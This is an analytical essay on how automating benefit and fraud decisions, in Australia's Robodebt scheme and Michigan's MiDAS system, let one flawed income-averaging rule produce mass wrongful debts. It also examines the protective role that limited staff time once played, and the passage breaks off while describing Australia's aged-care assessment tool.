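# Removing Human Bottlenecks: How Automation Turns Single Errors into Mass Harm

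## What is a human bottleneck in an administrative system?

A human bottleneck is the limit that staff time sets on how many cases an organisation can decide or pursue. Any agency that handles claims, tax returns or fines one at a time has this limit, because someone has to read each file and reach a view. In Australia, officials checking welfare payments used to review about 20,000 income discrepancies a year. Robodebt, the automated scheme that followed, sent about 20,000 notices a week from September 2016. Both figures come from the overview chapter of the public inquiry, available in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

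The two numbers count slightly different things, because a review was work done by an officer and a notice was a letter asking the recipient to explain a discrepancy. But under Robodebt, an unanswered letter could result in a debt without any officer looking at the file.

There were far more suspicious cases than the old limit allowed staff to investigate. Comparing tax and benefit records turned up roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink benefits programme, ranked the discrepancies by risk and investigated only the top 20,000 or so, because investigating the rest manually cost too much.

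### The stages of a benefit decision

A benefit case begins when someone who is out of work, studying or ill applies for a payment. In Australia, that person then reports any earnings while receiving the payment, because the Social Security Act 1991 ties it to what they actually earned in each fortnight.

Later the agency may check those reports by data-matching, which means comparing records from two sources and treating a difference as a sign of error or fraud. Centrelink compared its own files with the incomes employers had reported to the Australian Taxation Office. A difference proves little by itself, because an employer could report a single sum for a whole financial year while the recipient had reported each fortnight, and the periods did not have to match.

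So the agency makes an enquiry. In the older Australian procedure, a compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a ready explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay information, and only then decided whether the person had been overpaid and how much they owed. The agency then recovers the debt. Under Robodebt, the department deducted money from the payments of people still on benefit and required a repayment arrangement from those who had left. It could send debt collectors after people who did not respond, or take their tax refunds.

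Up to this point the agency moves the case forward, but the person affected has to contest the decision, which means noticing it, understanding it and objecting. The first stage is usually an internal review, in which an official of the same agency looks at the case again. The next is a tribunal, a body outside the agency that can set the decision aside. In Robodebt's time this was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had two tiers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) noted that a new body would soon replace it. The last stage is a court, in this case the Federal Court, which can rule on whether the agency had the law right. Internal reviewers and tribunal members normally correct only the case before them, while a court's reading of the law can affect every case of the same kind.

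### Random and systematic error

The damage a mistake does depends partly on whether it repeats. A hypothetical agency has 100 officers who each decide 200 cases a year, or 20,000 in total. Each officer gets 2 per cent of cases wrong, which makes 400 wrong decisions a year, but they go wrong in different ways. One misreads dates, another transposes figures, and a third is too hard on students. A colleague who rechecks a file will usually catch the mistake, because two officers seldom go wrong on the same case. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do is 0.02 × 0.02, or about 8 cases in 20,000. The officer who is too hard on students can do harm only in their own 200 cases.

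Suppose the agency now replaces the officers' judgement with one rule that is wrong for everyone whose earnings vary from fortnight to fortnight. If such people make up 30 per cent of the caseload, the rule produces 6,000 wrong decisions, and running it again as a check reproduces them all. This is a systematic error, meaning a mistake in a rule, assumption or data source that recurs in every case of the same kind.

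The financial effect also differs. Suppose each of the officers' 400 errors is worth $100 and is as likely to favour the claimant as the agency. The expected net effect is then zero, with a typical deviation of about $2,000 (100 times the square root of 400). If the rule overcharges claimants by $100 each time, its errors cost them $600,000 in total.

These figures are invented, and other assumptions would favour automation. A system with a correct rule would make none of these errors, while the 100 officers would still make 400 a year. A systematic error is also easier to fix once found, because the agency can change the rule and rerun the old cases.

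The Dutch student grants office has had problems with both an individual official's judgment and its computer system. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) recounts that the head of the office would sometimes see a student arrive by car and decide that anyone who could afford a car could afford to study without help. His judgment harmed the students he happened to see drive up. Later, the office's computer system applied a particular interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, and the administrative court rejected it.

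But staff who share a prejudice can also make systematic errors without computers. Before automation, the same office gave women smaller grants than men on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) attributes this to the informal codes that guided officials' decisions.

### Which steps a machine can take over

A computer can select the cases, gather the evidence, decide, notify the person or collect the money, and an agency can automate any of these steps without the others. Three systems show how much agencies differ in which steps they automate.

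| Step | Dutch speeding fines, after 1990 | Dutch child benefit, 2014 | Robodebt, from September 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting cases | Roadside cameras | Birth registrations, which trigger an application | Computer comparison of tax and benefit records |
| Gathering evidence | Camera photograph; police clerks enter the data | Other agencies' records, which parents can check | The recipient, mainly through an online form |
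| Deciding | Computer | Computer in 77% of cases, staff in the rest | Computer, with averaged income filling any gaps |
| Notifying | Computer | No notice of later changes in the amount unless the parent asks | Automatic letters |
| Collecting | Computer-generated demands | None, since the agency is paying out | Deductions, repayment arrangements, debt collectors |

The second row matters most. A speed camera gathers the evidence that a police officer used to gather, but Robodebt's computers did not take over the department's evidence-gathering. As Glenn explained, the department stopped using its legal powers to get pay information from employers and made recipients responsible for supplying it. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, the opening chapter of a 2017 Senate committee report, likewise describes the time-consuming work of checking tax figures against fortnightly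 records as "outsourced" to the recipients. Part of the bottleneck went away because the department stopped doing the work, so the software was only partly responsible for removing it.

The third row separates full from partial automation. In auto-adjudication, a computer system makes the whole decision and no person reviews it. The Dutch child benefit agency used it for routine claims, but passed a claim to a civil servant if the system flagged a fraud risk or if the databases held too little information on a cross-border case. The Dutch tax authority does much the same with 11 million returns a year. The computer decides about 90 per cent, and officials handle the rest. In both agencies, programmed criteria largely determine which cases reach a person.

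Automation can also stop payments instead of raising debts. Another Australian system unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 1,009 of the around 740,000 job seekers whose payments it administers, according to *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits*, an article from ACS, the country's professional body for computing.

### From street-level to system-level bureaucracy

The standard account of the people who work at the bottleneck is *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969), an American paper that predates most of these systems. It describes police officers, teachers and lower-court judges as street-level bureaucrats, public employees who deal with citizens constantly, have considerable independence in how they do it, and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. Because they have too little time and too few colleagues, they fall back on routines and shortcuts.

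A decade later, Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, concluded more broadly that these workers make policy as well as carry it out. A legislature may define who qualifies for a benefit, but what the public gets is the sum of thousands of choices by officials who have discretion over how a rule applies to each case.

Hiring more staff may not cure the shortage. Lipsky argued that demand for public services tends to grow until it absorbs the supply, and compared this to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane drew enough extra drivers to restore the traffic jam. Nor are human decisions necessarily careful. Lipsky wrote that overloaded officials at best use their discretion to find decent ways of processing people in bulk, and at worst give in to favouritism and stereotyping. One observer he cites watched a criminal court dispose of 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less.

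Lipsky nonetheless expected discretion to last. He thought that much street-level work was too complicated to reduce to instructions, and that the public wanted officials who could respond to unusual circumstances. He also doubted that society was ready to let machines make decisions about people. He made an exception for jobs in which an official meets the public but has little to decide, such as traffic duty.

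Two decades later, Bovens and Zouridis found that the Netherlands had automated almost exactly that. Until 1990, a Dutch speeding case could pass from a police officer to a prosecutor to a judge, each of whom could take the circumstances into account. Afterwards, a camera recorded the number plate and a central collection agency's computers sent out a fixed fine. Under the new law, a prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine if a driver showed that a road sign had been missing. At first, the penalty notice did not give the agency's telephone number.

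Student grants changed more gradually and show the mechanism better. In the original street-level bureaucracy, officials knew many of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store data and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, because printed decisions needed fixed categories and those categories needed fixed questions. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms and the computer decided alone, so an official judged a student's case only if the student lodged a formal objection. Once students began to enter their own data, the typists started to disappear too. The result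 is a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff build and maintain the system, run the operation, or answer queries and complaints.

When an agency automates its decisions, discretion passes from caseworkers to the system designers, lawyers and IT specialists who turn the statute into code, because they have to settle what its vague terms mean and which databases to connect. Their reading of a term such as "income" then applies to every case, not only to the files one caseworker handles.

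Bovens and Zouridis saw gains here. An official might look out of the window and take into account who came by car, but the software does not. They also cite research showing that the legal quality of decisions rises strongly when an expert system fully supports them. The same research found most errors where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis worried that programs would be rigid, since they apply the rule whether or not the result makes sense for the person concerned.

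The theory is meant to cover large agencies that make routine decisions under if-then rules, not teaching or social work. Some later studies found that front-line staff keep more room for judgement than the theory implies. Ministers and senior managers still have to approve what the designers propose, so responsibility does not pass to the programmers along with the discretion.

In later work, Zouridis and colleagues added that wrong decisions can be hard to correct. Agencies now reuse one another's data, so an income figure that the tax authority settles also affects means-tested payments elsewhere. In the systems they examined, staff who withdrew a wrong decision could not always delete it from the record, and sometimes could only attach a note marking it as inaccurate.

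Automation of this kind therefore lifts the limit on how many cases an agency can pursue and leaves far fewer people to interpret the rules. The claim to be tested is that removing the human bottleneck lets one error spread faster than people can correct it. Whether this is true depends on how many wrong decisions a system issues before anyone with the power to stop it finds out, and on how long that person then takes to act. The main rival explanation is that bad rules and officials who ignored warnings caused the harm, and that speed was secondary. Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS system for unemployment benefits and the United Kingdom's 2025 child benefit checks provide evidence on both explanations.

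## How did one assumption become a mass of wrong decisions in Australia and Michigan?

Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) both relied on income averaging, which divides a person's total earnings for a long period evenly among its weeks or fortnights. Both agencies needed to know what a claimant had earned in a particular fortnight or week, but employers' figures often gave only a total for a year or a quarter, so the agencies used the average as a guess. The guess is right for someone on steady pay but wrong for someone who worked for part of the period and claimed benefits for the rest, which is common among people on unemployment benefits.

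### Robodebt before and after automation

Centrelink officers had used averaging before, in limited circumstances and often after the recipient agreed that the result matched their real income. In late 2014 the Department of Human Services began planning to use it much more broadly, in a project first called "PAYG Clean Up". PAYG, or pay as you go, is the system under which Australian employers report wages to the tax office.

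The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, describes the calculation. The computer took a recipient's pay for the year from tax records, divided it by the number of fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. Where the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they did not, it demanded back the part of that fortnight's benefit that the supposed extra income would have cancelled.

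In practice the department often divided by the employment period that the employer had entered, which could still be the whole financial year.

The Royal Commission's overview chapter, which Tasmanian Times reprinted, identifies five differences between Robodebt and the old procedure. The most important was how the department used tax data. A mismatch used to be a reason to open a file, but under Robodebt the tax figure became the primary evidence of what someone had earned, and the department could raise a debt on it even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it.

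The burden of proof also shifted to recipients. They got a gross income figure and the period it covered, and if either was wrong and they could not disprove it, they faced a debt and possibly a 10 per cent penalty. Many had little chance of finding the evidence. The department was asking about jobs from up to five years earlier, but its website, at least when the scheme began, advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business or would not help. Some recipients did not want to approach a former boss they had fallen out with, or to reveal that they had been on benefits.

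The department averaged a recipient's income by default unless the recipient supplied other information that it accepted. This affected people who replied honestly as well as those who never replied. The first letter asked recipients to go online and confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned. Someone who saw the right employer and the right annual total would naturally confirm both, and the screen had no warning that the computer would then spread the total over the whole period and bill them for any resulting debt. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online version.

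The expected savings depended on removing officers from the process. The designers left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online, and managers told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. Letters to former recipients went to their last postal address on file or to their account on myGov, the government's online portal, which many of them had stopped checking. The department's 2015 pilots had already suggested that most people would not respond.

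The fifth difference was that the department checked several past years at once instead of one year at a time. It first targeted 866,857 discrepancies from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, and later budgets extended the scheme to 2017–18. The planners seem to have reasoned that these discrepancies meant hundreds of thousands of uncollected debts. The Commission rejected this reasoning, partly because officers had probably already found most of the money in the high-risk files they reviewed for each of those years.

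These changes did far more damage together than any would have done alone. Averaged figures would have harmed few people if officers had still checked them with employers before raising a debt. Demanding old payslips would still have been unreasonable without averaging, but a person who could not find them would not automatically have owed thousands of dollars.

The software also had faults besides averaging. When it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it could count the same earnings twice. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it treated some allowances wrongly. These were ordinary programming errors that better testing could have caught, whereas the department wanted the computer to average.

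### A worked example

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then spends 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Their employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year and gives no dates.

Suppose also that the first A$100 of income a fortnight does not affect the benefit (the "free area") and that each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents (the "taper"). The real thresholds and rates depended on the type of payment and the year.

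| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit to reduce | A$0 |
| Reduction under averaging | No benefit to reduce | A$450 |

The A$450 is half the difference between A$1,000 and A$100. Over 13 fortnights it adds up to a false debt of A$5,850, even though both the person and the employer told the truth throughout. A 10 per cent penalty would bring the bill to A$6,435.

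Averaging moves wages from fortnights when this person was working into fortnights when they were claiming benefits. It understates their pay by A$1,000 in each fortnight of work, but they were claiming nothing then, so there is no underpayment to offset the debt.

A small change in the facts would have removed the debt. If the employer had entered the correct dates, the computer would have divided A$26,000 by 13 and assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight of work and nothing to the rest. If the person had earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights and reported it, the average would have matched the reported income. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, eventually advised that averaged tax data could help to prove a debt only with further evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income, over periods exactly matching those the employer had declared.

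A large share of people on benefits don't meet that condition. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings throughout a year. Students are especially exposed to averaging errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student who leaves study for a job midway through a tax year would have much the same record as the person in the example.

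### How averaging got through

The department's main defence was that it used averaging as a last resort, when a recipient had been given the chance to provide better information and had not done so. It argued that the average was then the best evidence available. But a recipient's failure to respond is not evidence of how their pay was spread over the year, and better evidence was missing mainly because the department had stopped asking employers for it.

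Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A policy adviser there also warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income.

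The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a general manager at the Department of Human Services had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officers of the other department while they prepared this submission. This supports the rival explanation that bad rules and the people behind them did the harm. The designers built the averaging rule into the software deliberately, and they would have learned little from faster error detection that the lawyers had not already told them. But automation made it possible to apply the rule to several hundred thousand people whose files no officer would otherwise have opened.

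### Counting Robodebt's victims and its cost

After the government abandoned averaging, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts that the Royal Commission put at A$1.751 billion. The average refund was a little under A$2,000.

Other sources give different numbers of victims, mostly because they count different groups. A Senate committee's report of May 2022, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government had pursued about 381,000 of them to repay almost A$752 million. The other 52,000 or so were presumably people who had a debt on their record but had paid nothing towards it.

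The Australian Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. That wider figure may include people who had to answer a letter but never owed a debt. There is a case for including them, since the Commission described the process as stressful and time-consuming even for those who proved they owed nothing. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says that around 400,000 members of a class action received compensation on top of any refund, and that more than half of them got less than A$300.

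The 866,857 figure counts discrepancies rather than people, so someone whose records did not match in each of the three years would appear three times. The 99,404 averaged debts from January 2017 are a count of people, but they cover only the first months of the online version. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guide for the agency's staff, lists four versions of the programme under different names.

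Adding the refunds to the write-offs gives about A$2.5 billion, but this may count the refunds twice. The Senate committee's A$1.73 billion is a total for all the debts, including those that people had repaid, and it is very close to the Commission's A$1.751 billion, so both figures may describe the same debts.

### MiDAS

Michigan built its system after the 2008 financial crisis. State unemployment had peaked at 15.3 per cent, and by 2010 the Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. State auditors had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency wanted software that would check eligibility, find fraud and recover the money.

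*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, decided in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, traces the state's use of averaging, which it called "income spreading," to CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting firm that advised the agency and managed the project. CSG recommended that staff "prorate earnings" when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible information. As in Australia, averaging was meant as a fallback for missing evidence. CSG also wanted the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh.

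CSG suggested that MiDAS should recommend a decision and an examiner should review it, although an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. The agency instead let the computer issue fraud findings by itself from October 2013. A second company, FAST Enterprises, configured the software, but the agency supplied and controlled the software's "logic trees", the chains of if-then rules that determined the outcome. In a later ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded that the head of the agency's policy unit had not reviewed whether income spreading was legal. He did say he had advised against the fraud rules, without success.

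A case began when MiDAS found a difference between an employer's records and a claimant's. Michigan employers reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depended on what a claimant earned each week. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes the case of Kevin Grifka, a plaintiff in an early lawsuit, who had earned $9,407.13 before losing his job in early February. The agency divided this by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 each week, including the weeks when he was out of work and claiming benefits.

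Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs in the *Cahoo* case, received a notice listing her earnings as exactly $733.45 a week for 13 consecutive weeks. Wages that uniform are a strong sign of averaging. The agency decided that it had overpaid her by $362 in each of those weeks, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of $18,824, for a total bill of $23,530. An employee had opened the case, but the computer moved it from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her case is more useful for showing how the agency calculated the bill than as evidence that she was innocent.

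Averaging was only one of the agency's assumptions. When an employer and a worker disagreed about why a job had ended, MiDAS accepted the employer's account, according to a lawyer who represented many of the claimants. The reason matters because people who quit are generally not eligible for unemployment benefit. Carmelita Colvin's employer, a cleaning company, reported that she had quit. Colvin said the company had suspended her and never called back, which she took to mean she had lost the job. The agency charged her with fraud and demanded over $13,000. Years later, at a court hearing, the employer acknowledged that it had relied on second-hand accounts from two other workers.

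After MiDAS flagged a case, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic contact received it in their online account with the agency, along with an email asking them to check the account. Claimants normally used the account while they were receiving benefits and had little reason to open it afterwards. They had 10 days to answer, or 14 if the agency corresponded with them on paper. CSG had suggested making it clear that a reply was required, but the new form did not warn claimants that not responding would lead to a fraud finding.

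If a claimant did not answer the multiple-choice form by the deadline, MiDAS's logic trees required a finding that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Certain combinations of answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant had indicated that any false statement was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, but the court found that MiDAS had no programming that could determine a person's intent.

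The system then issued the notices, usually overnight. Two of them had the same title and form number but different contents. The claimant had 30 days to appeal, after which MiDAS demanded repayment with a penalty and interest. If the claimant did not pay, it intercepted federal and state tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the claimant's wages.

The penalty was four times the overpayment in all but the smallest cases, so someone charged with a $10,000 overpayment would owe $50,000 before interest. State law set this rate, which Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* calls by far the highest in the country. The computer charged the penalty without anyone considering whether it was deserved. Robodebt's penalty was only 10 per cent, but it also depended on the claimant having broken a reporting duty, and the Royal Commission saw no sign that anyone had considered what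 evidence would show this.

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) gives two examples of the whole sequence. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910 for fraud. He protested online and on time, as the rules required, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been eligible for every payment and had concealed nothing. Teddy Broe missed the deadline to protest because the notices went to an online account he no longer used. His bill grew to more than $8,000, and the agency took his tax refunds before it reconsidered the case and ruled in his favour. It eventually returned both men's money.

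### What the 93 and 85 per cent figures mean

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed its old cases in stages. These reviews produced two widely quoted reversal rates (the share of reviewed or appealed decisions that are overturned).

The first came out in December 2016. The agency had reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases by the count used at the time, so more than half were still waiting for review. FOX 17 (2016) reported that 2,571 people would get refunds totalling $5.4 million.

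The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final figures in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. It had reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of those findings. It reversed a smaller share of the remaining cases, which an investigator had also handled. The Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* reported that the agency overturned 43,928 findings altogether and owed people more than $20.8 million.

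The two percentages are consistent. If the 40,195 computer-decided cases include the 22,427 from the first review, the agency must have reversed about 74 per cent of the other 17,800 or so, which brings the overall rate down to 85 per cent. The better figure for the whole system is 85 per cent, because the 93 per cent covers only an early batch, and nothing suggests that the agency chose it at random.

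Accounts of the scandal often apply early figures too broadly. Kohl attaches the 93 per cent error rate to more than 60,000 fraud determinations, and both Kohl and Carr write that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The 40,000 figure seems to date from when the agency was still reviewing cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), published that February, gives it as the approximate number of residents whose cases were under review, including those whose fraud findings the agency later upheld. The final count of people under review was 49,910. Some had more than one case, so the number with at least one reversal is uncertain. It would be about 35,000 if reversals were spread across people in the same way as cases.

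The agency said in August 2017 that in most of the reversed cases, the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, it had discovered that the wages were not earned in the weeks when the person was claiming. If the agency is right, most people whose cases were reversed did owe something, so the 85 per cent reversal rate does not mean that 85 per cent had been entitled to all their benefits.

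The distinction is only a partial defence. A claimant who had made an honest mistake worth $4,706 would have owed at most that amount, not $23,530, and would not have had a record of fraud. Colvin said a county sheriff's office turned her down for a job because of the charge and the outstanding debt.

The agency's statement is also hard to reconcile with figures it had published three months earlier. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72 per cent of them, or nearly 5,000, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wage figures, which it said employers were often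 reluctant to do. Without those figures, nobody could tell whether the claimant had worked in the weeks concerned, though some claimants probably had. The agency confirmed in just 5 per cent of the reversals that there was no overpayment, but it had not established an overpayment in the averaged cases either.

Computer-only cases may have been different, since a missed questionnaire was enough to produce a fraud finding in them. The safest conclusion is that the great majority of MiDAS's fraud findings were unsupported. Those affected included clear false positives such as Bauserman, people who owed money after an innocent mistake, and people whose true position the agency never worked out. The size of each group is unknown.

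### The flaw the two systems shared

Both systems inferred weekly or fortnightly income from a total for a longer period, but such a total does not show when the money was earned. Many different work histories could add up to $9,407.13 in a quarter.

If someone earns a total of *S* in *W* out of *N* periods, averaging wrongly assigns *S* × (*N* − *W*) / *N* to periods when they did not work. In the Australian example, that is A$26,000 × 13/26, or A$13,000. If Grifka worked for about five weeks of the quarter, it is $9,407.13 × 8/13, or roughly $5,800. The error is zero for someone who worked throughout, and for a given total it rises with the share of the period spent out of work. The averaging rule was therefore hardest on the people who most needed the benefit. Michigan's quarterly figures kept the error within 13 weeks, whereas an Australian annual figure could assign wages earned in July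 to the following June.

Claimants can make the same inference and get into trouble for it. Northern Express reported on a woman with a part-time job whose employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, a smaller version of the calculation Michigan had used against claimants. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, the figures did not match, and the computer flagged her. It took her a year and a half to clear herself of fraud.

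Employers' payroll records could have settled many of the disputed cases in both places. A 2017 settlement now requires the Michigan agency to obtain wage records that let it match pay to a particular week.

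## How did limited staff time protect people without anyone planning it?

Australia's old limit of about 20,000 reviews a year existed because the department couldn't afford more. It also protected people on benefits, though nobody had set it for that purpose, because most doubtful cases went no further and an officer who did open a file could find out what had happened before sending anyone a debt notice.

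### Five ways that staff limited the harm

The simplest protection was the limit on how many cases staff could handle. If the department had told its officers to average everyone's income, they would have needed 43 years, at 20,000 cases a year, to get through the 866,857 discrepancies that Robodebt first targeted. The rule would have been just as wrong, but a court could have rejected it before officers had opened most of the files.

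A cap also forces an agency to choose which cases to pursue, and Centrelink chose those it ranked as riskiest. Suppose that 80 per cent of the 20,000 riskiest discrepancies reflect a real overpayment, but only 30 per cent of the other 280,000 do. Staff who open only the riskiest files will contact 4,000 people who owe nothing, while a computer that pursues every discrepancy will contact 200,000. The caseload has grown 15-fold, but the number of people wrongly pursued has grown 50-fold, because the extra cases are less likely to involve a real overpayment. How much the cap helps depends on how well the agency ranks cases. If overloaded officials choose by prejudice, as Lipsky feared, the cap protects the people they favour rather than those least likely to owe money.

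Staff can also gather facts that are missing from the file. When Michigan introduced MiDAS, it laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud claims, Undark reported. An investigator might have learned from one phone call that the evidence from Carmelita Colvin's employer was second-hand, which the employer didn't admit until late 2019, about five years after the fraud charge.

Staff may also notice an absurd result. An examiner with a few minutes for Khadija Cole's file might have wondered why her wages were identical to the cent for 13 weeks. It is hard to say how often staff catch these errors, because a case that an examiner quietly drops leaves no wrong decision to count.

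Finally, staff can object. A Michigan examiner who objected to the fraud penalty could spare the claimant whose case they were handling. The lawyers who doubted that Robodebt was legal could only advise, and the scheme went ahead.

Having few staff caps the number of cases an agency can pursue and leads it to choose strong ones. Fact-finding, noticing problems and objecting to them require only that someone with enough time and authority to act looks at the case. An agency that tripled its workforce would therefore weaken the cap but could keep the protections that come from human review. Robodebt and MiDAS largely removed both kinds of protection at once.

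### What the Michigan figures show about human review

The best available comparison comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's review of fraud findings that nobody had appealed. MiDAS had opened all of these cases, deciding some alone and referring the rest to an investigator.

| | Computer alone | Also sent to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
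| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

If the investigators' findings had been as weak as the computer's, the agency would have reversed about 9,300 more of them. The investigators' work may not account for the whole difference, because the agency did not assign cases at random. The computer-only group probably included many people who had never answered the questionnaire, while investigators may have received more cases with real evidence. In that case, the agency would have reversed a smaller share of the investigators' findings even if their work had added nothing.

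The comparison could also understate what investigators did, because it covers only people who received a fraud penalty. If an investigator cleared a claimant, there was no penalty to review, so that success does not appear in the figures.

Even so, 44 per cent is a very high reversal rate for an accusation as serious as fraud. Much of it came from averaging wages, which explains about half of the 9,900 reversals if that total includes the nearly 5,000 that the agency had earlier put down to averaging. An investigator who accepts an averaged wage as the claimant's real weekly pay will repeat the computer's mistake. If human review helped, it helped most where the investigator looked for evidence that the computer did not have.

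### Practical limits as a legal protection

American privacy lawyers had already noticed that people rely on such limits without knowing it. The Supreme Court case *United States v. Jones* (2012) concerned police who had attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed it for four weeks. Justice Samuel Alito, in a concurring opinion joined by three other justices, wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for a month would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so police would have done it only in an unusually important investigation.

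Harry Surden had described this idea more generally in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). Legislators rarely prohibit what is too expensive to do, so people come to rely on the expense as they would on a legal right. Surden called these protections structural rights. When technology lowers the cost, the protection disappears without a legislature voting to remove it. This happened in Australia, where no statute had limited Centrelink to 20,000 reviews a year, so the number could rise without Parliament repealing anything.

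In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that covert pursuit by car cost about $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker used for 28 days cost about 36 cents an hour. They proposed a rough test for courts, under which a new technique probably violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper. Automation also made each additional benefit case much cheaper to handle.

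In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues argued that governments should deliberately preserve some inefficiency when they automate enforcement. Legislators write many laws on the assumption that officials will be lenient and will miss most offences, so perfect enforcement makes the same law much harsher. In Michigan, for example, examiners' reluctance to impose the fourfold penalty had softened it in practice, but MiDAS applied it automatically.

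The theory about surveillance applies only partly to benefits. Someone being followed has an interest in privacy even if they are guilty, but someone who was overpaid has a much weaker claim to stay undiscovered. Limited staff time protects both honest and dishonest claimants, so the case for keeping that limit is strongest where the agency can't yet tell them apart.

### Why a signature is not enough

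Requiring a person to approve each decision may not solve the problem, because that person may spend almost no time on it. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, computers at the American health insurer Cigna flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the company's list of approved treatments for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

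At 1.2 seconds each, one doctor could sign 300,000 denials in 100 hours. At two minutes each, the same work would have taken 10,000 hours, or about five doctors working full-time for a year. The doctors could sign so quickly because they did almost none of the work that makes review useful. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone find a missing fact or notice that the denial makes no sense.

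### Australia's aged-care assessors

In Australia's aged-care system, a human assessor spends much longer on each case but has little power over the result. The assessor interviews an older person, records their health and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and may use clinical tests. An algorithm then sets the level of funding under Support at Home, a programme that began in November 2025. The level depends on what the person can do unaided, how far their needs are already met, and any complicating factors.

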